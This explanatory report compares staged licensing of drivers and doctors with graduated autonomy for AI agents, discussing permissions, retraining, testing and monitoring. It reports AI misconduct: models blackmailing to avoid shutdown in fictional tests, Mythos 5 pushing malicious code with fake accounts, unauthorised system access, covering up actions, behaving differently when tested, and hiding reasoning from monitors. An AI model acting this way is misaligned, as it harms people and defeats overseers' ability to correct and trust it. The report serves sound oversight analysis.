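But demotion helps only if the lower level is safer. According to Anthropic's figures, users catch far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check does. The blocked actions might make users more alert for a while, as visible failures did in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Removing the agent's ability to delete or publish would be a more dependable demotion.

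The lower level must also block other routes to the same result. An agent that loses its delete tool can still delete files if it can run any command. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from an agent, which then tried another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

Shajari warns that a written rule guarantees nothing if the system can't observe or enforce it. Shajari tested the trading design only in simulation, which can't show that it would prevent harm in a real business.

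Expiring permissions need a different justification for AI agents than for doctors. A surgeon's permission lapses because skills fade without practice. An agent's skills don't fade if its model is unchanged, but its surroundings change, as when a supplier alters a website or customers start asking new questions. Renewal should therefore include tests on recent work, and a model update is a reason to review the permission early.

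Local testing carries over most directly, because a medical AI system, like a resident, can perform differently in a new hospital. Alon Bergman draws that lesson from the Epic Sepsis Model and calls local testing "nonnegotiable" in the Penn LDI interview.

A simple example shows how good results can fail to travel. Suppose an alert detects 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those without it:

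1. In a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 80 of them and 90 others. Nearly half the alerts (47%) are correct.
2. In a hospital where 20 of 1,000 have sepsis, it flags 16 of them and 98 others. Only 14% of the alerts are correct.

These numbers are invented, not the Epic model's results. The alert is as accurate for each type of patient in the second hospital as in the first, but staff in the second would soon learn to ignore it.

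Missing information can also cause errors. In the cardiology trial, the AI system didn't receive the dates of scans, so it concluded that two measurements of one patient's heart contradicted each other, when the patient had been treated between them. A hospital could find such faults by running the system on past cases before letting it affect anyone's care.

Bergman also argues that federal review of AI models is misdirected, because the clinical risk arises where a hospital uses the system. On this view, a national licence could set a minimum standard but couldn't replace the hospital's own test.

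### Who could skip the stages?

In most US states, teenagers can avoid graduated licensing by waiting until 18, although researchers dispute whether doing so increases crashes. Users can skip the stages much more easily with an AI agent, often by changing a setting.

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half had written rules that approve some of these commands in advance, and many were broad enough to let the agent run any code.

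*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them (28%), the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A similar share of Claude Code sessions, 25%, start with checks bypassed, so these figures don't show that bypassing is more dangerous. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of users.

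A developer could also avoid the stages by launching in a state with looser rules, and anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave out the checks. Eric Bressman told Penn LDI that federal inaction is producing a patchwork of state policies, and Bergman wants a federal certificate that binds every state. Such a certificate would help with commercial medical systems but not with a patient who asks an ordinary chatbot for advice.

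A milder scheme may prevent more harm than a strict one if more people stay in it. Suppose everyone starts with the same risk. If a strict scheme prevents 80% of harm among those who follow it, but half of people bypass it, it prevents 40% of the total. A milder scheme that prevents 60% and keeps 90% of people prevents 54%. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted automated checks partly because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permissions.

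### What does staging cost?

Limits on agents reduce the useful work they can do, just as limits on teenage driving make it harder for teenagers to get to jobs and see friends. Anthropic reports that business customers using automated checks submit about 25% more code changes than those who approve actions by hand. The effect of manual approval on useful work may be smaller, because the keenest users probably switched to automated checks first, and more code changes don't always mean more useful software.

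Close supervision can stop good work along with bad. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users. The supervisors reduced harm mainly by ending tasks when an agent did something unexpected, and supervising took considerable effort.

Delaying autonomy for AI agents could do the most harm in medicine. Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. Patients there wait weeks or drive for hours, but a licensed AI system might see them the same day. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that about 60% of Americans with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart disease that can cause sudden death, don't know they have it, and that more than half of US states have no specialist centre for it.

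Neither example justifies letting an AI system work alone. The cardiology trial and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) both tested doctors who used AI, so they show what is lost by withholding AI advice but not what is lost by supervising it. In the second study, 13 family doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of simulated consultations with AI help, compared with 62% without it. They may also have followed some wrong suggestions, but the study was too small to tell.

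A company can make safeguards less burdensome by restricting only the most dangerous actions. New South Wales, for example, banned new drivers from carrying groups of young passengers late at night but left most other trips unrestricted. Similarly, a company could require an agent to get approval for permanent deletions, large payments and public posts, but let it read files and write drafts freely.

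## Which parts depend on how people learn and behave?

Graduated licensing and residency depend on people improving with practice, maturing and caring about the consequences of their mistakes. A deployed AI agent does none of this simply by working, so its developer and operator have to improve it and take responsibility for its mistakes. Agents may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which makes a trial period less informative. Their clearest advantage over people is that one correction can reach every copy of a model.

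### Do agents learn by doing?

New drivers' crash risk falls steeply in their first months of driving alone, whatever age they start. According to Simons-Morton and Ehsani, they learn fastest in the first 1,000 miles and six months. For *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (2018), Day, Thompson and colleagues interviewed 13 people aged 17 to 19 in the north of England roughly one, two and three months after they passed their test.

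All 13 drivers said they came to control the car with less conscious effort. They also felt better able to predict what other drivers would do, and they learned partly from mistakes, such as pulling out into too small a gap. Decisions felt different without an instructor in the car. But everyone also reported driving faster as they grew more confident, so the interviews can't show which change makes new drivers safer.

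If driving alone teaches things that lessons can't, a licensing system has to let people drive alone before they are fully safe. For similar reasons, people worry that closely supervised residents won't be ready for independent practice.

Giving an AI agent more freedom doesn't help it learn if its weights, the numbers that determine how its model responds, stay fixed after release. A company can therefore supervise the agent indefinitely without holding back its development, though longer supervision takes up reviewers' time and slows the work. The people around the agent do learn during a trial, because they find out which tasks it gets wrong.

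Agents can gain from experience in other ways. An agent can save notes and read them before the next task, its operator can rewrite its instructions, and its developer can retrain the model.

Better instructions can help an agent a lot. In the Digital Apprentice pilot, material about an expert's methods raised an agent's scores, though the pilot didn't follow the agent over months of work.

An agent's notes are useful only if someone catches its mistakes. Simons-Morton and Ehsani point out that drivers often make errors without a crash or near miss to alert them, and that repetition without feedback may produce complacency instead of expertise. Similarly, an agent that saves every uncorrected task as a success could keep repeating an error and recording it as a success. Notes may also pass on bad habits, as they seemed to do to a small extent in Vaid's cheating experiments.

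An agent that keeps adding to its notes also becomes less like the version that earned its record. Drivers have a mild form of this problem. Seven of the 13 new drivers told Day and colleagues that switching to a different car after the test had set back their skills.

### How far does retraining carry over?

Retraining comes closest to human learning because it changes the model itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how well retraining works against serious misconduct by Anthropic's Claude models. The tests gave an agent a strong goal in a fictional setting and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

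Anthropic taught its Claude 4 models to behave well by training them almost entirely on chats without tools. That was enough for a chatbot, but the good behaviour didn't carry over reliably once the models could use tools. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Misconduct in the fictional tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
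| Similar examples with better reasoning about ethics and values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those examples | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

Training on the advice examples matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data, even though those examples looked least like the tests. The model trained on them also did best in a separate automated audit of its conduct. Training on test-like scenarios lowered misconduct in the tests but not in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without removing much of it.

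If a company demotes an agent after a failure and the retrained agent passes the test it failed before, the developer may have fixed only its behavior on that test. Before deciding that the retraining worked, the company needs to test the agent in situations that differ from both the original failure and the training examples.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail in the fictional test from 65% to 19%. Gains of this kind lasted through a later round of training that rewarded the model for good results, which is encouraging because a model can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something else.

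Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended conduct they had trained on beforehand. A certificate listing only an agent's final training would not show this difference.

Retraining has also worked on a wider range of faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten faults already had public tests, so the study is a poor guide to faults that nobody has thought to measure.

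A more recent assessment from inside Anthropic, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less optimistic. Lindsey writes that training a model to behave as intended often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who were describing methods that had worked surprisingly well on older models. Together, the two accounts suggest that retraining can improve behaviour broadly, but that a developer can't assume it has without testing.

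### Does anything correspond to growing up?

Age and experience have separate effects on crash risk, and Day and colleagues cite some evidence that experience matters more. Compared with adults, teenagers are more willing to take risks, have less self-control and respond more to their friends. Simons-Morton and Ehsani think brain development probably contributes to this, but they say researchers haven't established how much. Some of what looks like maturing may also be new drivers getting used to driving. A few of those in Day's study said the thrill of driving fast wore off within three months.

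A minimum age works because most people become more careful as they get older, whether or not anyone teaches them. An AI model's weights don't change with time. The nearest equivalent to getting older is a new generation of models, which is sometimes better behaved. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models misbehaved far less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in situations unlike their training.

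Models don't reliably improve from one generation to the next, though. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both AISI and Anthropic found this model more aggressive than any other they tested, including older ones.

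A model's trained behaviour may also be less stable than an adult's judgement. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, a change that wouldn't affect how an adult drives. They suspect that the model then behaves like the AI systems in the fiction it learned from.

A waiting period for an agent is therefore useful only if people spend it looking for faults, and some faults take a long time to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August because its first search missed the relevant records. A six-month waiting period would have ended before anyone knew about it.

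### Can punishment deter an agent?

People drive more carefully when they could lose money or their licence for a mistake. Six of the drivers in Day's study had a telematics device, which lets an insurer track their driving. All six felt that it kept them within the speed limit. Over time they noticed that it missed some breaches, and they tended to drive a little faster. These are a few people's own accounts, but they fit the usual view that deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught.

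When a teenager loses a licence, their friends may slow down too. But an AI agent has no income, insurance premium or career to lose, so the company shouldn't expect the prospect of demotion to make it careful beforehand. Demotion still limits the harm the agent can do.

A threat can change what a model does, but not always in the intended direction. In the fictional test scenarios that prompted Kutasov's work, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Later training has made this much rarer in Claude, but the result is still a reason not to rely on threats of shutdown, since they can give an agent something to resist.

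A sense of duty may be easier to reproduce in an AI agent than fear of punishment. Doctors have professional standards that apply even when nobody is checking, including honesty about their mistakes. Developers can train a model on reasons for behaving well, as Kutasov and colleagues did. But Lindsey notes that AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so an agent's own report isn't enough to show that it did nothing wrong.

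Penalties can influence the people and organisations behind an agent. After the incidents, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to an operational security failure and two faults in the models: reasoning that justifies what the model is already inclined to do, and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most testing only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

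Both organisations had their reputations at stake, and both changed how they work. That is roughly what we would want from a doctor after a serious error. But these changes came after the errors, so they don't show that the threat of penalties prevents such errors.

It is also harder to assign responsibility for an agent than for a driver alone in a car. In the four cases Anthropic investigated, Anthropic built the model, an outside partner built the tests, and a configuration error connected them to the internet. When several organisations are involved, each may assume another has checked. A staged scheme should therefore name the person who is responsible for the agent at each level and give that person the power to withdraw its permissions. Utah's agreement with Doctronic falls short of this because it shields the named doctor from state discipline.

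### One model, many copies

A driver's licence applies to one person, whose bad habits don't automatically spread to everyone else who passed the same test, but copies of an AI model share its faults. Suppose each newly trained doctor independently has a 10% chance of having a dangerous habit. Among 100 doctors, we would expect about ten to have it, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than one in 1,000. If 100 agents instead run on one model that has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, there is a 90% chance that none of them has it and a 10% chance that all of them do.

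The average number of unsafe workers is ten in both cases, but only the agents are likely to go wrong together. A hospital can rely on its other residents while it deals with a careless one, but a company whose agents all use the same model may have to stop them all at once.

A faulty update can also spread before anyone notices. In April 2025, ChatGPT became extremely flattering and encouraged impulsive actions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* says that OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only from users' reports. Releasing an update to a small share of users first would limit this kind of harm. This form of staging controls the number of copies instead of each copy's permissions.

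A shared flaw may not appear in every run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. If that is the true rate, five runs would show no unsanctioned actions 31% of the time, and it would take 13 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The tests gave the model internet access and removed its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower, and finding the problem should take far more runs.

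Testing is more efficient when agents share the same weights. If 100 identical agents each complete three similar tasks without a failure, the company has a record of 300 tasks that applies to all of them. If 100 drivers each completed three safe trips, we would still know almost nothing about any one driver. This only works if the agents have the same instructions and tools, and they become less alike if each one builds up its own notes.

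Developers can also search the records of many copies of a model at once, whereas no hospital could review everything its residents had done. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known cases and no others as serious. However, a Claude model may overlook some of the problems that another Claude model causes.

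Once a developer finds a fault, it can retrain the model and replace every copy it controls. Medicine has no equivalent, because each doctor has to learn a new lesson individually. The correction doesn't reach people who have downloaded the old version or companies that put off the update, and the retraining may fix less than the developer hoped.

### Do agents behave the same outside a test?

A trial period is informative only if behavior during the trial resembles behavior afterwards. People often behave better when someone is watching. Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that an adult passenger lowers crash risk for drivers of all ages, and that teenagers' risk jumps when supervision ends. A driver in Day's study said that nobody speeds with an instructor in the car, because they would fail.

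AI models increasingly recognise tests. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research. The report adds that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, or act differently as a result.

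Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognising a test affects what Claude does. It examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and scored how strongly any awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts in which the link was clear:

| Model | Transcripts with a clear link |
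|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures don't show that Mythos 5.2 would have behaved badly in 43% of cases if it had thought they were real, because its choice could still have been harmless. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A company would need that estimate to adjust an agent's trial record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

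Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when tested after the AISI incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

An invented example shows how misleading a clean record could be. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of its trial tasks as tests and does them all properly, but fails 5% of the tasks it takes to be real:

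1. In a trial of 300 tasks, it takes only 30 to be real.
2. The chance that it fails none of those 30 is about 21%.
3. If it passes, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1%. In real work, it fails five times as often as that.

An agent that believes it is being tested may also take risks it would otherwise avoid because it thinks nothing is at stake, as a driver might in a simulator. In the four cases of unauthorised access, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to real systems.

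Some models also consider how a trial might change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found this while reviewing routine tests for the safety organisation Apollo Research. Without being asked, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its actions might be used in training and could make similar behaviour more likely in future models. The tests didn't mention training.

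In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals and act on them later, though Højmark and Newman don't report that GLM-5.3 did this. They think the reasoning probably came from training in which the model learned to pursue rewards, and urge developers to look for it throughout training and disclose any they find.

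Learner drivers, like AI agents, can behave well during a test and differently afterwards. But an examiner who sees someone park neatly can be fairly sure they know how to park, because skill is hard to fake. A trial is therefore more reliable evidence of what a person or an agent can do than of what they will choose to do later, which makes it better evidence for tasks where the main danger is incompetence.

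Reading an agent's written reasoning helps reveal its choices, but may become less dependable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is one reason Anthropic's researchers are working on ways to examine a model's internal activity directly.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that people need to monitor agents in use because developers can't yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended. In a staged scheme, this means continuing to check after the last promotion. A company could review a random sample of finished work indefinitely, as Utah plans to do with renewed prescriptions, without marking in advance which tasks it will check. If the sample shows a higher failure rate than the trial did, the company should reduce the agent's freedom, whatever the reason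 for the increase.
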